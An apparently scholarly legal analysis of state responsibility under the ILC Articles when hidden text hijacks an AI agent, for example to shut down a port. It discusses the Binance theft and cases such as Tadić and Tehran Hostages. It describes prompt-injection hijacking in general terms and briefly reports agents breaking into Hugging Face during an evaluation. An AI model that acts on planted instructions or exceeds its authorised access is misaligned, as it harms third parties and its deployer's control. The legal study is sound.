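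On Mačák's account, instructions require the state to decide on a particular act and assign it to a subordinate. One order is enough, and the contractors count as subordinates if they accept it and carry it out. B doesn't have to specify the details, so a ministry in B that tells the contractors to take over A's freight agent and use it to stop the port need not know what hidden text they will write or where they will put it. But a general call for patriotic hackers to attack D is not enough, because it doesn't specify an operation or who should carry it out.

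Sharing a state's aims does not amount to acting on its instructions either. Mačák cites the Honker Group, Chinese hackers whose reported targets included Taiwan, the United States, Japanese institutions and a Tibetan dissident. These targets suggest that the group had much the same aims as Beijing. That may be enough for a political accusation, but it does not show that Beijing ordered the attacks.

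Direction requires a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate's conduct. The state may then be responsible for particular acts it did not expressly order. As evidence of this relationship, Mačák would look for threats or inducements, an idea he takes from a 2005 ruling by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. His example is Stuxnet, the virus that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges and that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it, probably without knowing its overall purpose, and some of the work may have gone to organisations involved in cybercrime. Mačák thinks that guiding such teams over a long period was too continuous to count as instructions and too distant to count as control.

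Mačák accepts the effective control test. He quotes the scholar Stefan Talmon's formulation, which requires that the state be able to control how an operation begins, proceeds and ends. In a hijacking, B's officials would have to be able to start the takeover, steer it and stop it.

The drafting history is good evidence that the Commission meant to create three standards, but how much direction adds in practice is less clear. Crawford himself later wrote that courts tend to read "direction or control" as a single standard, although Mačák points out that he cited no cases. A long relationship could make up for a missing order, but it would not make B responsible for every hijacking its regular contractors attempt, because the direction must relate to the specific operation.

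The Stuxnet example has a different weakness. If American or Israeli officers assembled the virus and released it, Article 4 covers the release, and the programmers' status hardly matters. The same is true if a freelancer writes the hidden text and an officer of B plants it where A's agent will read it, because D can base its claim on what the officer did.

### Five versions of State B's role

The table shows the result for five things B might have done in the port case, each taken alone. It assumes the contractors are a company with a chain of command, because the overall control test would not otherwise apply. Even then, applying the test is generous to D, because *Tadić* was about armed forces.

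| What B did | Instructions | Direction | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied the hacking tools | No | No | No | No, unless B also helped plan operations |
| Paid a retainer | No | Only if B also guided the work | No | No, unless B also helped plan operations |
| Named A's agent as the target | Yes, if this was an order | Only if B was guiding the contractors over time | No | Only if B also gave support |
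| Approved each step | Probably | Yes | Yes, if B could also stop the operation | Only if B also gave support |
| Praised the result afterwards | No | No | No | No |

Supplying the contractors with tools and money is not enough to attribute the hijacking to B, as similar support was not enough in *Nicaragua*, though B might still have breached an obligation of its own by supplying them. A retainer is slightly better evidence for attribution than a gift of software, because it is an inducement and suggests that the contractors expect to take orders, but it does not show that they were acting on orders in this case.

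Chatham House notes that a state does not meet the Article 8 threshold merely by suggesting targets. If B named A's agent but the contractors were free to decline, B only suggested a target. If they were not free to decline, B ordered the hijacking. That order may still not cover the port shutdown, which is what D is complaining about. If B said it wanted the agent in order to shut down the port, D has little difficulty attributing the shutdown to B. If B said only that it wanted the agent, A can complain about the hijacking, but D must show that the shutdown was part of the job.

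Approving each step is the only one of the five that satisfies effective control, and only if the contractors would have stopped had B refused. Otherwise, they were only keeping B informed. B's involvement could fail the overall control test if B gave no money, training or other support, but D would not need that test once it had proved effective control, the stricter test.

In practice B would probably combine several of these roles. Mačák gives the example of a state that supplies malware to hackers and coordinates the choice of targets with them, and concludes that it would probably meet the overall control test but not the effective control test. A ministry that pays a retainer, provides software and discusses targets every few months is in the same position, so the result depends on which test applies. D should first look for an instruction. If the ministry once told the contractors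 to take over this agent, D can rely on that order without having to resolve the dispute about *Tadić*.

### Loose online groups

A loose online group will almost never be organised enough for the *Tadić* test to apply. The Chamber had in mind groups with a structure, a chain of command, a set of rules and outward symbols of authority. Mačák thinks online groups such as Anonymous or the Honker Group would very rarely have these features. Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, reports that some groups active in current wars have thousands of hackers in their social media channels, but that their links with states are in most cases blurred or absent. A large membership does not help D, since people who join a channel have not agreed to obey anyone.

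Killnet, a pro-Russian group, is a borderline example. According to Chatham House, it told the BBC in 2023 that it accepted the Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers, and its leader translated them into Russian and circulated them on Telegram. So it had a leader and, at least on paper, some rules, but a chain of command also requires members who normally obey the leader, and circulating rules does not show that they do.

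D's remaining option is to prove that B gave specific instructions to particular people. If an officer of B told three administrators of a channel to hijack A's agent, and they did it, their conduct is attributable to B. It would be much harder to attribute the acts of hundreds of followers who joined in after reading a post, because they may have had no dealings with B. But one person can hijack an agent by writing a hidden instruction, and in that case there is no group whose organisation D could prove.

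If B only encouraged the group, D may have no claim even against the officials who encouraged it. Mačák discusses reports that Russian government agents used chatrooms in 2007 to urge hackers to attack Estonian networks. The agents' own messages would be acts of Russia under Article 4, but international law has no general rule against inciting others to do wrong, only particular rules on matters such as genocide. He suggests that states could agree on a rule against incitement for cyber operations. D's position is stronger during an armed conflict, because states must not encourage private people to violate humanitarian law.

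### Contractors who exceed their orders

Article 7 does not apply to proxies under Article 8, so B is not automatically responsible when its contractors do more than it asked. Under the Commission's commentary, B's responsibility depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Incidental conduct here means conduct that forms part of carrying out the job, and it is attributable to the state. The same commentary uses the word differently when it excludes conduct that was only incidentally associated with an operation and escaped the state's control.

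Suppose B orders the contractors to use A's agent to copy the port's cargo records, and their clumsy copying overloads the port system and shuts down the port. B did not want the shutdown, but it happened in the course of the task, so D has a good argument that it is B's act. If the contractors instead copy the records and then shut down the port to demand a ransom for themselves, they have probably gone clearly beyond the mission. They certainly have if they keep their access to the agent and use it a month later against a bank in another country.

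Mačák gives a similar example, in which a state hires a company to test the security of government networks and the company's employees use their access to attack another state. He concludes that the first state is not responsible. That case is easy because the original task was harmless. Under the Commission's principle, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. But an order to hijack another state's agent will often be unlawful in itself, at least towards A. B would then have difficulty relying on the principle, though D would still have to show that its losses came from the mission and not from a private venture.

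Vague instructions do not protect B either. If an official tells the contractors to "do something about D's port" and leaves the rest to them, B takes the risk that they will read the order broadly. But according to Mačák, the original instructions must show that the state wanted to authorise the unlawful conduct, however loosely it expressed this.

If B had effective control of the whole operation, it is also responsible when the contractors ignore its instructions, for example by keeping the port closed two days longer than B told them to. These cases all concern choices by people. An agent that does more than its hijackers intended raises a separate problem.

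### Adopting a hijacking afterwards

Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for conduct that was not originally attributable to it if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The leading case, *Tehran Hostages*, arose when militants seized the United States embassy in Iran on 4 November 1979. The ICJ (1980) divided the events into two phases.

The first phase was the attack, which lasted about three hours. The militants had no official status, so the Court would have attributed the attack to Iran only if a competent organ of the state had charged them with that specific operation. Three days earlier, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on students "to expand with all their might their attacks" against the United States and Israel. The Court thought it would be going too far to treat this as an authorisation to seize the embassy, and noted that the militants reportedly claimed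 the plan as their own. It held that the congratulations Khomeini reportedly telephoned that evening did not change the "initially independent and unofficial character" of the attack. Iran was responsible in this phase only for its own failure to protect the embassy.

The second phase began once the militants held the building. On 5 November the foreign minister said that their action had the government's "endorsement and support". The next day Khomeini told a different group of militants to leave the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, but he gave no such order about the American embassy. On 17 November he decreed that the premises and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States returned the former Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy. The Court held that Iranian organs had turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of Iran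 by approving them and deciding to prolong them, and that the militants had become agents of Iran.

Iran became responsible because it both approved of the occupation and decided to continue it, using the hostages as leverage. If B's president congratulates the contractors after the port has reopened, B has approved of the shutdown but has not continued it. If the contractors still control A's agent and the president announces that the port will stay closed until D drops a tariff, the situation is close to that in Tehran, and B is responsible for the shutdown at least from that point.

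A state's approval of a finished operation may also be enough if the state clearly claims the operation as its own. In 2017, President Putin accepted the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections. Chatham House finds these remarks insufficient, but thinks that Article 11 might have applied if he had unequivocally endorsed the hackers' acts as part of a Russian state effort. A government that uses proxies so that it can deny involvement is unlikely to give such an endorsement. Hijackings also tend to be short, so there will often be no continuing situation for the government to adopt. By contrast, the embassy occupation had lasted more than six months when the Court gave judgment.

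### The Binance theft

At the end of October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that the theft itself took only minutes. Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps required no AI. Binance was both the deployer of the hijacked tool and the victim, whereas in the port case the hijackers use one party's agent to harm another.

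The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, about two days after the theft. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes the FBI as saying that the country "was responsible for the theft". The quoted statement doesn't identify a ministry, unit or officer, and Article 4 depends on whether the thieves belonged to a state organ.

News reports also describe the perpetrators in ways that have different legal consequences. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, calls TraderTraitor a hacking group. *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (The Korea Times, 2026) uses the name for the operation, and Radcliffe uses it for a continuing North Korean campaign. Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a British banking association, told Radcliffe that TraderTraitor was "believed to be" a state-sponsored group.

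If the hackers serve in a unit such as Bureau 121, which Chatham House treats as a state organ, the theft is an act of North Korea even if they exceeded their orders. If they are contractors, a claimant would have to prove under Article 8 that they acted on North Korea's instructions or under its direction or control. "State-sponsored" could describe either arrangement. It could also describe a group that receives money and shelter from the state but chooses its own victims, in which case Article 8 would probably not apply. The hackers' nationality is not enough to attribute the theft to North Korea.

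The FBI may well know more than it has published. American prosecutors have been more specific in other cases. Chatham House cites a 2020 indictment that accused six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, of deploying destructive malware around the world. The indictment also stated that the hacking group Sandworm was part of the GRU. If a claimant can prove those facts, it can attribute the conduct to Russia under Article 4.

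Even so, an indictment is a step towards criminal attribution, which identifies who broke a country's criminal law. Legal attribution under the Articles depends on those people's relationship with a state. A court could convict a North Korean hacker of the Binance theft without deciding who the hacker worked for, and North Korea could be responsible for the theft even if nobody stood trial. In its announcement, the FBI also joined the Secret Service and criminal investigators from the American tax authority in asking cryptocurrency companies to block transactions from the addresses the thieves were using. A company can do this without knowing whether the thieves are officers, contractors or freelancers.

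American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes. If the Binance money also ends up funding them, that would be useful evidence that the thieves work for the government, but profiting from a theft does not by itself make the theft attributable to the state. A claimant might argue that a government which knowingly takes the proceeds adopts the theft by its conduct. *Tehran Hostages* gives this argument only limited support, because Iran publicly announced that it would keep the hostages, and Article 11 requires the state to acknowledge the conduct as well as adopt it.

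## Whether the agent's autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility

Even if State D proves that the contractors acted on State B's orders, B may argue that they wrote only a few lines of text and that State A's agent chose which port system to disable and how. B could use this argument to deny that the shutdown was its act, that it caused D's losses, or that it intended them. The argument is weak on attribution but stronger on causation. Denying intent would matter for the few obligations that depend on it.

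### The agent as a tool

Article 8 covers "a person or group of persons" acting for a state. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), argues that the article can apply even though an agent is not a person, because the relevant person is whoever uses the software. People control an autonomous system in advance, by giving it a goal and the means to pursue it, so autonomy changes the form of their control without ending it. One of his examples is Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which each program had to defend its own server while attacking those of its rivals. Mayhem's decisions about whether to patch a vulnerability often surprised its developers, but they had set its goal and supplied the techniques it used.

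Haataja then imagines a state instructing a proxy to sabotage a uranium plant. The proxy releases software that can learn, which also damages a plant in a third country. He would probably attribute that damage to the state too, as incidental to the proxy's mission. B's defence therefore fails on attribution if B ordered the contractors to stop the port, because it is the contractors' conduct that counts and they did what B asked.

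This approach also resolves a difficulty with effective control, which in Talmon's formulation includes control over how an operation ends. No one can withdraw a planted sentence once the agent has read it, but Haataja requires the state to control the proxy when the proxy programs and releases the software. That seems right, because Article 8 concerns control over people, and an army still controls its gunners after they fire a shell.

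Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. She argues that in criminal law, a commander who launches an attack with an autonomous weapon has performed the act of attacking, even if a fault in the weapon sends it towards civilians. The fault may affect the commander's guilt, but not whose act the attack is. The same holds for a state, because its armed forces act for it whatever weapon they use. Gaeta relies on Roberto Ago, who told the International Law Commission that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". She fears that any other approach would let governments blame unlawful attacks on software that nobody can explain.

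Both writers have a single user in mind, but a hijacked agent has two, the deployer and the hijacker. Haataja argues that software cannot act outside its instructions because it cannot act contrary to its programming. This is hard to dispute for conventional malware but less convincing for an agent built on a language model, because planted text can turn the agent against its deployer's instructions. The hijacked agent is in a sense still following instructions, but D cannot tell from this whose instructions they were.

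Gaeta's reasoning has a similar problem. She writes that if the people who deploy a system act for a state, it is irrelevant whether the breach came from the system's autonomous action. Taken literally, this would make the port shutdown an act of A, because A's ministry deployed the agent. She probably did not mean that, since she attributes unintended strikes to "the state that directed and launched the attack", and A did not launch an attack.

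A tool's effects are most sensibly attributed to whoever was using it to produce them. If a thief drives a ministry's truck into a shop, the crash is attributed to the thief, and the same reasoning applies when an agent is completely taken over. With hidden instructions, however, the agent may keep scheduling A's freight while also working against the port, so D has to ask which instruction it was carrying out when it disabled the port system. The answer will usually be obvious, because nothing in A's freight business required disabling the port. It would be less obvious if the planted text merely exaggerated A's own goal. For example, if the text gave A's cargo absolute priority, the agent might clear a berth by cancelling every other ship's booking. That step would serve both A's instruction and B's, and D would have some basis for treating both states as users.

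### The search for human conduct

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), thinks attribution needs more analysis than this. She starts from the Commission's requirement of a human act or omission, adds that this conduct must have helped to cause the breach, and asks whose conduct does so in four situations.

When a vision aid helps a soldier recognise objects that the soldier can also see directly, the soldier's conduct is what matters for attribution. An air defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming threats, and its operator has almost no time to abort an attack, so Boutin focuses on the conduct of the commanders or politicians who deployed the system and set its limits. A system that recommends targets is a harder case because its operator formally decides but may be unable to assess a recommendation based on more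 data than a person can read. If so, she would again focus on the people who chose to adopt the system. She also considers future systems that might evolve beyond human control, whose link to any human decision could be too weak to support attribution.

As systems become more autonomous, state responsibility depends less on the conduct of operators and more on the conduct of the people who decide to deploy the systems. Boutin concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

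Gaeta objects that Boutin wrongly treats causation as part of attribution. The Commission's commentary bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on a factual causal link, so the text favours her view. She also finds an inconsistency. If the decision to switch on an air defence system is close enough to what the system hits to support attribution, the decision to field a more independent system should be too. Boutin could reply that a commander knows roughly what an air defence battery will shoot at, while nobody may know what a self-directing system will do. But that difference concerns foreseeability, which is relevant to breach or reparation and not to attribution.

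In an ordinary military operation the disagreement changes little, because the operator, the commander and the minister all work for the same state. It matters more in a hijacking. If D follows Boutin's method upwards from the freight agent, it reaches the officials in A who deployed the agent, perhaps without testing how it handled planted text. Their decision contributed to the shutdown, but so did the decision by people in B to take the agent over. D can use her method to identify both groups, but not to determine which of them attacked the port.

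D has to look at what each state's officials decided to do. A's officials decided to run a freight service, and B's decided to stop a port. D can attribute the attack to B and the deployment to A, but it must then identify an obligation that each act breached. A's breach, if there was one, would probably be carelessness.

### Treating the agent as part of the state

Some writers have considered attributing a machine's conduct directly to a state, without looking for a human act. Gaeta discusses a 2013 paper in which Guarino suggested recognising autonomous software as a "state agent" and marking its code with a signature or watermark showing whether it is civil or military. Boutin considers whether the future systems she imagines could count as acting on a state's instructions or under its control within Article 8. Gaeta presents this as Boutin's solution, which is a little unfair, because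 Boutin calls the idea problematic. She objects that it treats AI systems as independent subjects and indirectly supports giving them moral agency or legal personality, and she would rather preserve the role of humans.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that existing autonomous weapons raise no special problem, because a commander is responsible for authorising their use. But if a state ever fielded a lethal system that could change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework, she thinks it might be fairer to treat the system as a state agent, much like a state organ.

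She illustrates the difference with villagers who are fleeing a raid at night, carrying machetes, and run towards a military base whose defence system mistakes them for attackers. In one version, sentries confirm the threat and a commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval.

The proposal is attractive when a state's own machine goes wrong in this way, because the state that fielded it is responsible and the victims need not find the official whose decision explains the deaths, but it gives the wrong answer for a hijacked agent. A state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority, so treating the freight agent as an organ would make the attack on D's port an act of A. Article 6 attributes an organ's conduct to a second state only if the first state placed the organ at the second's disposal, and A did not lend its agent to anyone.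 Guarino's watermark would not help either, since it would still identify the agent as A's while B's contractors were directing it.

Treating the agent as a "person" under Article 8 avoids that result, because the article depends on whose instructions the agent was in fact following. But those instructions came from the contractors, so D would have to prove that the contractors were acting for B whether or not the agent counts as a "person".

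Haataja considers whether a government could avoid responsibility for software by giving it legal personality in domestic law, much as it might set up a separate company. A 2016 report in the European Parliament did raise the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Haataja concludes that the move would fail because responsibility under international law depends on an entity's real connection with the state, and people acting for the state would still have created the software and set its goal.

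For hijackings, the tool view is the most convincing of these approaches, if "user" means the party whose instruction the agent was carrying out, not simply the party that owns it. The inquiry then focuses on the contractors, and A remains answerable for its own decisions.

### What the hijacker caused

If the hijacking is an act of B and breaches an obligation owed to D, Article 31 requires B to make full reparation for "the injury caused by the internationally wrongful act". D must therefore show that the breach caused its 100 million dollar loss. Causation can also matter in deciding whether there was a breach. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that the ban on force requires causation, because a state breaks the ban only by causing forcible effects such as deaths or destruction. The United Nations Charter contains no test of causation,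 so he borrows those that courts use for reparation.

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the state's conduct. Without the planted text, the agent would have gone on scheduling freight, so B's conduct is a cause. A's decision to deploy the agent is also a cause, because there would otherwise have been nothing to hijack. The test allows several causes and does not rank them.

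The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough alone. If a second group had planted similar text in the same freight data, each group could say that the port would have closed anyway. Some scholars would ask instead whether the conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, but Buchan finds little indication that international courts have adopted this test. The problem could become more common with agents than with missiles, because anyone who can edit a shipping record can plant an instruction in it.

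Courts also exclude harm that is too remote, but they have no single test for remoteness. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". Bosnia received no compensation because it could not show that Serbian action would have averted the genocide. Other tribunals have asked whether the harm was proximate or foreseeable.

Buchan's preferred test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the harm in the ordinary course of events. If so, the state's precautions do not excuse it, unlike under a negligence test.

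Two arbitrations illustrate the distinction. In 1928, arbitrators held that Germany should have foreseen that its attacks on Portuguese posts in Angola would lead to an uprising there. In a 1956 case, Greece had moved a French lighthouse company out of its premises, and a fire later destroyed the company's property at the new site. The arbitrators held that the loss was neither a foreseeable nor a normal consequence of the move.

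The Angolan case weakens B's defence. An "intervening cause" is a new and independent event that cuts the link between conduct and harm. The people who rose up in Angola made their own decision, but it did not cut the link, because Germany should have expected it. Buchan takes the same approach to a virus that a state has hidden in a nuclear plant's isolated network. If a technician accidentally releases the virus onto the internet, the state is still a cause of the damage it does elsewhere. If human choices and mistakes like these do not break the link, it is hard to see why a choice of method should break it merely because an agent made it. B has to show that it could not reasonably have expected anything of the kind.

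How much this helps D depends on what the agent did. If the contractors' text directs the agent to disable the port's booking system and the agent does so, causation is easy to establish. The contractors wanted the port to stop working, so a tribunal is unlikely to find the resulting losses too remote.

Now suppose the text directs the agent only to keep D's containers in the port for a week. The contractors expect it to lose some customs forms. Instead it gains access to the crane controls and locks them, and a crane drops a container on two dock workers. B caused the delay it wanted, even though the agent achieved it in an unexpected way. The injuries are harder, because nobody wanted them, and the answer depends on how precisely B had to foresee them. If liability requires B to have foreseen locked cranes, B is probably not liable for the injuries. If it requires only that B foresaw that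 an agent with access to port machinery might hurt someone, B probably is. The broader test is better, because people give an agent a goal so that it will find steps they did not list, and a state that takes advantage of this cannot treat every unlisted step as unforeseeable.

Buchan's view on testing supports this. If a state deploys a system without being able to predict its behaviour accurately, he would treat almost all the resulting effects as foreseeable. A hijacker usually knows less about an agent than its deployer does and has fewer chances to test it, so by the same reasoning this ignorance should count against the hijacker.

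Some critics object that almost anything is foreseeable, which would make liability unlimited. Buchan replies that the test is objective. This does not fully answer the objection, because a reasonable state also knows that agents are unpredictable. The agent's access might be a more useful limit on liability. B should have expected harm through the systems the agent could reach, but perhaps not the bankruptcy of a bakery whose flour was waiting on the quay.

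The hardest case is harm that occurs after the contractors have left. They let the port reopen and stop sending instructions, and a month later the agent deletes the records of a medical warehouse in D. B did not cause the deletion if it was an ordinary error that the agent would have made anyway, but B did cause it if the planted text was still in the agent's memory and led to the deletion. The contractors' departure would not then excuse B, just as a navy is still responsible for its mines after its ships have sailed home.

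But perhaps the contractors switched off a safety check to reach the port, nobody at A's ministry noticed, and an ordinary error got through. D also has a good argument in this case, because anyone who disables a check should expect the mistakes it would have caught. B's position improves if the ministry discovered that the check was off and kept the agent running to avoid delays, because that would be a new, informed decision by someone else and a much stronger candidate for an intervening cause than anything the agent did.

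Buchan applies the same test to deployers. If someone hacks a state's AI system and reprograms it to attack civilians, the state is still a legal cause of the harm if it should have expected such interference, but not if it had good reason to think the system was secure. This test looks severe for anyone who deploys an agent today, since hidden instructions are a well-known weakness. However, a deployer can foresee that someone might hijack an agent without foreseeing what the hijacker would do with it. Buchan's examples are mostly drones and military software, which could obviously do serious harm if hijacked. A ministry that deploys a freight agent might expect fraud or lost cargo, but not an attack on a foreign port.

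Interference that falls short of a takeover can also make a state responsible. In Buchan's example, a state jams a drone and the drone crashes. The state is not responsible for the crash if it could reasonably have expected only to cut the drone's link to its operator. If Russian jamming sent Ukrainian drones into Finland and the Baltic states, Russia might have been able to make this argument about the earliest incidents, but it would be much harder to make about the incursions of November 2026, after months of similar ones.

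### What the hijacker intended

D does not have to prove intention for a claim based on sovereignty because, as Haataja notes, that obligation has no mental element. D probably does have to prove it for a claim based on non-intervention, since coercion seems to imply intention. Whether the ban on force requires intention is disputed.

According to Buchan, most writers on the subject think a state's responsibility for a use of force depends on its intent, but they could mean several things. The state might have to intend to hit the particular target it hits, to use force against the particular state that suffers it, or just to use force against anyone. The second version is the most common among the few who have examined the question. Buchan rejects all three and would hold a state responsible for forcible effects that it should reasonably have expected.

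The table applies each version to B's use of A's agent against a container terminal in D, assuming the damage is serious enough to count as force.

| What happens | Intent to hit that target | Intent to use force against that state | Intent to use force against anyone | Buchan's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrecks the intended terminal | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It wrecks a different terminal in D | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach if B should have expected this |
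| It wrecks a terminal in State E | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach if B should have expected this |
| B wanted only to copy records, but the agent wrecks the terminal | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if B should have expected this |

Much of the argument concerns the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's intervention in Yugoslavia. The pilots, using an outdated map, killed several Chinese nationals. China protested a gross violation of its sovereignty but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. Supporters of an intention requirement infer that China saw no breach because the United States had not meant to attack it.

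Buchan replies that China condemned the bombing whether or not it was deliberate, and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. These statements are weak evidence for either side, because diplomats protesting in the Security Council had little reason to be precise about which rule they meant.

Buchan has better evidence in governments' recent statements about cyber operations. None of the statements he reviewed makes intention a condition for breaching the ban. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the words "reasonably expected" would be unnecessary if only intended effects mattered. But these statements are mainly about deliberate operations whose effects spread, so they are weaker evidence about a malfunction, where the state did not mean to carry out a hostile operation.

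In most hijackings B will gain little by denying intention, because someone planted the text for a reason. The denial becomes useful when the agent goes beyond the planted text, as in the last two rows of the table. On the tool view, a tribunal would then look for the intention of the people who acted for B. If the agent were an organ of the state, the tribunal would also have to decide whether the agent's goal could count as the state's intention, and the writers who propose that status would need to answer that question.

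The same issue arises in armed conflict under the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska finds modest support in practice, including a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, for the view that the rule includes a mental element, so that an honest and reasonable mistake may not breach it. Gaeta thinks such mistakes don't affect whether a state has breached many of the rules of armed conflict. Suppose a hijacker feeds false images to a weapon so that it identifies villagers as soldiers. If Gaeta is wrong, the deployer may be able to plead an honest mistake, but the hijacker could not, because it knew the images were false.

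### An intrusion without a hijacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?* traces the attack to an evaluation. No outsider had taken over the agents. OpenAI is a private company, but a government laboratory could run a similar evaluation. Suppose A's defence ministry did so, and its agents broke into a company in D.

A would have no hijacker to blame, and attribution would be straightforward. Gaeta would treat the intrusion as A's act because A's officials were using the agents. Boutin would probably attribute it to A through the officials who approved the evaluation and set its limits. Under Pacholska's approach, it would also be attributed to A if the agents were independent enough, since only A gave them a task in this example. Whether an agent is a tool or an organ therefore makes little difference to attribution until a second party gives the agent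 instructions.

Causation and intention would be harder to establish for D than in the port case, because nobody wanted the harm. Buchan discusses software that a state programs to copy data, but which on its own deletes the data or shuts down networks to achieve its goal. He would hold the state responsible if it launched the software without reasonable confidence in how it would behave. As far as he knew, the technology had not reached that stage. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that it now has, and a laboratory that runs a similar evaluation from now on will find it difficult to call the result unforeseeable.

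If the ban on force required hostile intent, D would have no claim under it even if the agents' damage were grave enough to count as force. That is a good reason to prefer Buchan's test, and it is stronger here than in a hijacking, where someone usually meant to do harm.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed machine autonomy and responsibility mainly in relation to weapons. In its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons said that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts involving such weapons. It added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. This makes it difficult for a government to argue that a weapon's autonomy leaves no state responsible. But the statement applies only if a state has committed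 a wrongful act, and it does not specify when a strike by a hijacked weapon would be one.

Liivoja and Väljataga note that the same group of experts had earlier agreed that states developing weapons with autonomous functions must consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. That agreement concerns weapon design and leaves open who is responsible if the safeguards fail.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a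 binding text might not help D, because a freight agent is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

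## Whether the state that deployed the agent remains responsible

Attributing the attack on the port to State B does not release State A, because two states can each be responsible for the same harm. D also has practical reasons to pursue A, since B denies everything and keeps its records in its own territory, while A admits that the agent belongs to its transport ministry. D could argue that the shutdown was A's own act, or that A was careless and broke an obligation by running an agent that outsiders could take over. The second argument is much stronger, although Article 7 seems at first to make the shutdown an act of A.

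### Disobedient officials and stolen tools

Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who disobey orders, and the freight agent departed from A's instructions to schedule cargo.

The rule developed partly to solve a problem of proof. When Italy consulted other governments in 1898 about a dispute with Peru, Spain answered that any other rule would invite abuse, because outsiders can rarely establish whether an official acted on orders. The commission in *Caire* would have held Mexico responsible for the two officers even if their superiors had countermanded an order, because their position gave them authority and the use of the barracks.

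B's contractors have no such position in A. Like the thief in the ministry's truck, they used something A never gave them. Article 7 would cover the shutdown only if the agent were itself a state organ, as some writers propose.

D might rely on appearances, since the agent used the ministry's credentials when it contacted the port. But the test of apparent authority only separates an official's public acts from private ones, so it requires an official. Even the acts of real officers are not always attributable to the state. In *Gordon*, summarised in *Recent Opinions of the General Claims Commission United States and Mexico*, two Mexican officers held a friendly target practice in a fort. They did not notice a ship beyond the low wall on which they had put the target, and they injured an American engineer on board. Most of the commissioners rejected the claim because the shooting was a private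 enterprise and Mexico had taken adequate steps to prosecute the officers.

Spain's point about proof is harder to answer. A ministry that wanted to hurt D could attack the port with its own agent and then publish logs showing planted instructions. Extending Article 7 to everything a state's agent does would defeat this tactic, much as the present rule stops governments from disowning their officers. But it would also hold every genuine victim of a hijacking responsible as the attacker, which would benefit B. It seems better to treat a faked hijacking as a problem of evidence and to expect A to open its records.

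Article 7 does apply if someone inside the ministry helped the hijackers. Suppose an official in A takes a bribe from B and hands over the agent's keys. The commentary treats taking a bribe to perform an official act as one way of exceeding authority, so handing over the keys would be A's conduct. B would be responsible under Article 8 or Article 17 for corrupting the official. If the official then used the keys to make the agent attack the port, D would have a good argument that the attack was A's act too, because the official had access to the agent only through the job.

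### Lent organs and directed states

Article 6 would help A if it applied. When one state places an organ at another's disposal, and the organ exercises the borrowing state's governmental authority, the organ's conduct is attributed to the borrowing state. The commentary's examples include a health unit that works under a foreign government's orders during an epidemic. In the *Chevreau* case of 1931, a British consul in Persia lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate, and the arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible to France for his negligence in that role.

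The borrowing state must have exclusive direction and control of the organ, and the lending state must have agreed to the arrangement. A successful hijacker may well have that control, but A did not agree. The commentary excludes even the case of an occupied state forced to let another state's organs replace its own, and A's consent is weaker still because it did not know what was happening. The agent would also have to be an organ of A, which it is not on the tool view.

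The shutdown does not become A's act just because Article 6 does not apply. That article only transfers to the borrowing state conduct that would otherwise belong to the lending state, and B is already responsible for its own people under Article 4 or Article 8. Consent would matter if A had lent B the agent for a customs operation and B had then used it against D. If B alone directed the operation, A could rely on Article 6, assuming a tribunal accepted that software can be a lent organ. If the two ministries gave joint instructions, both states would be responsible.

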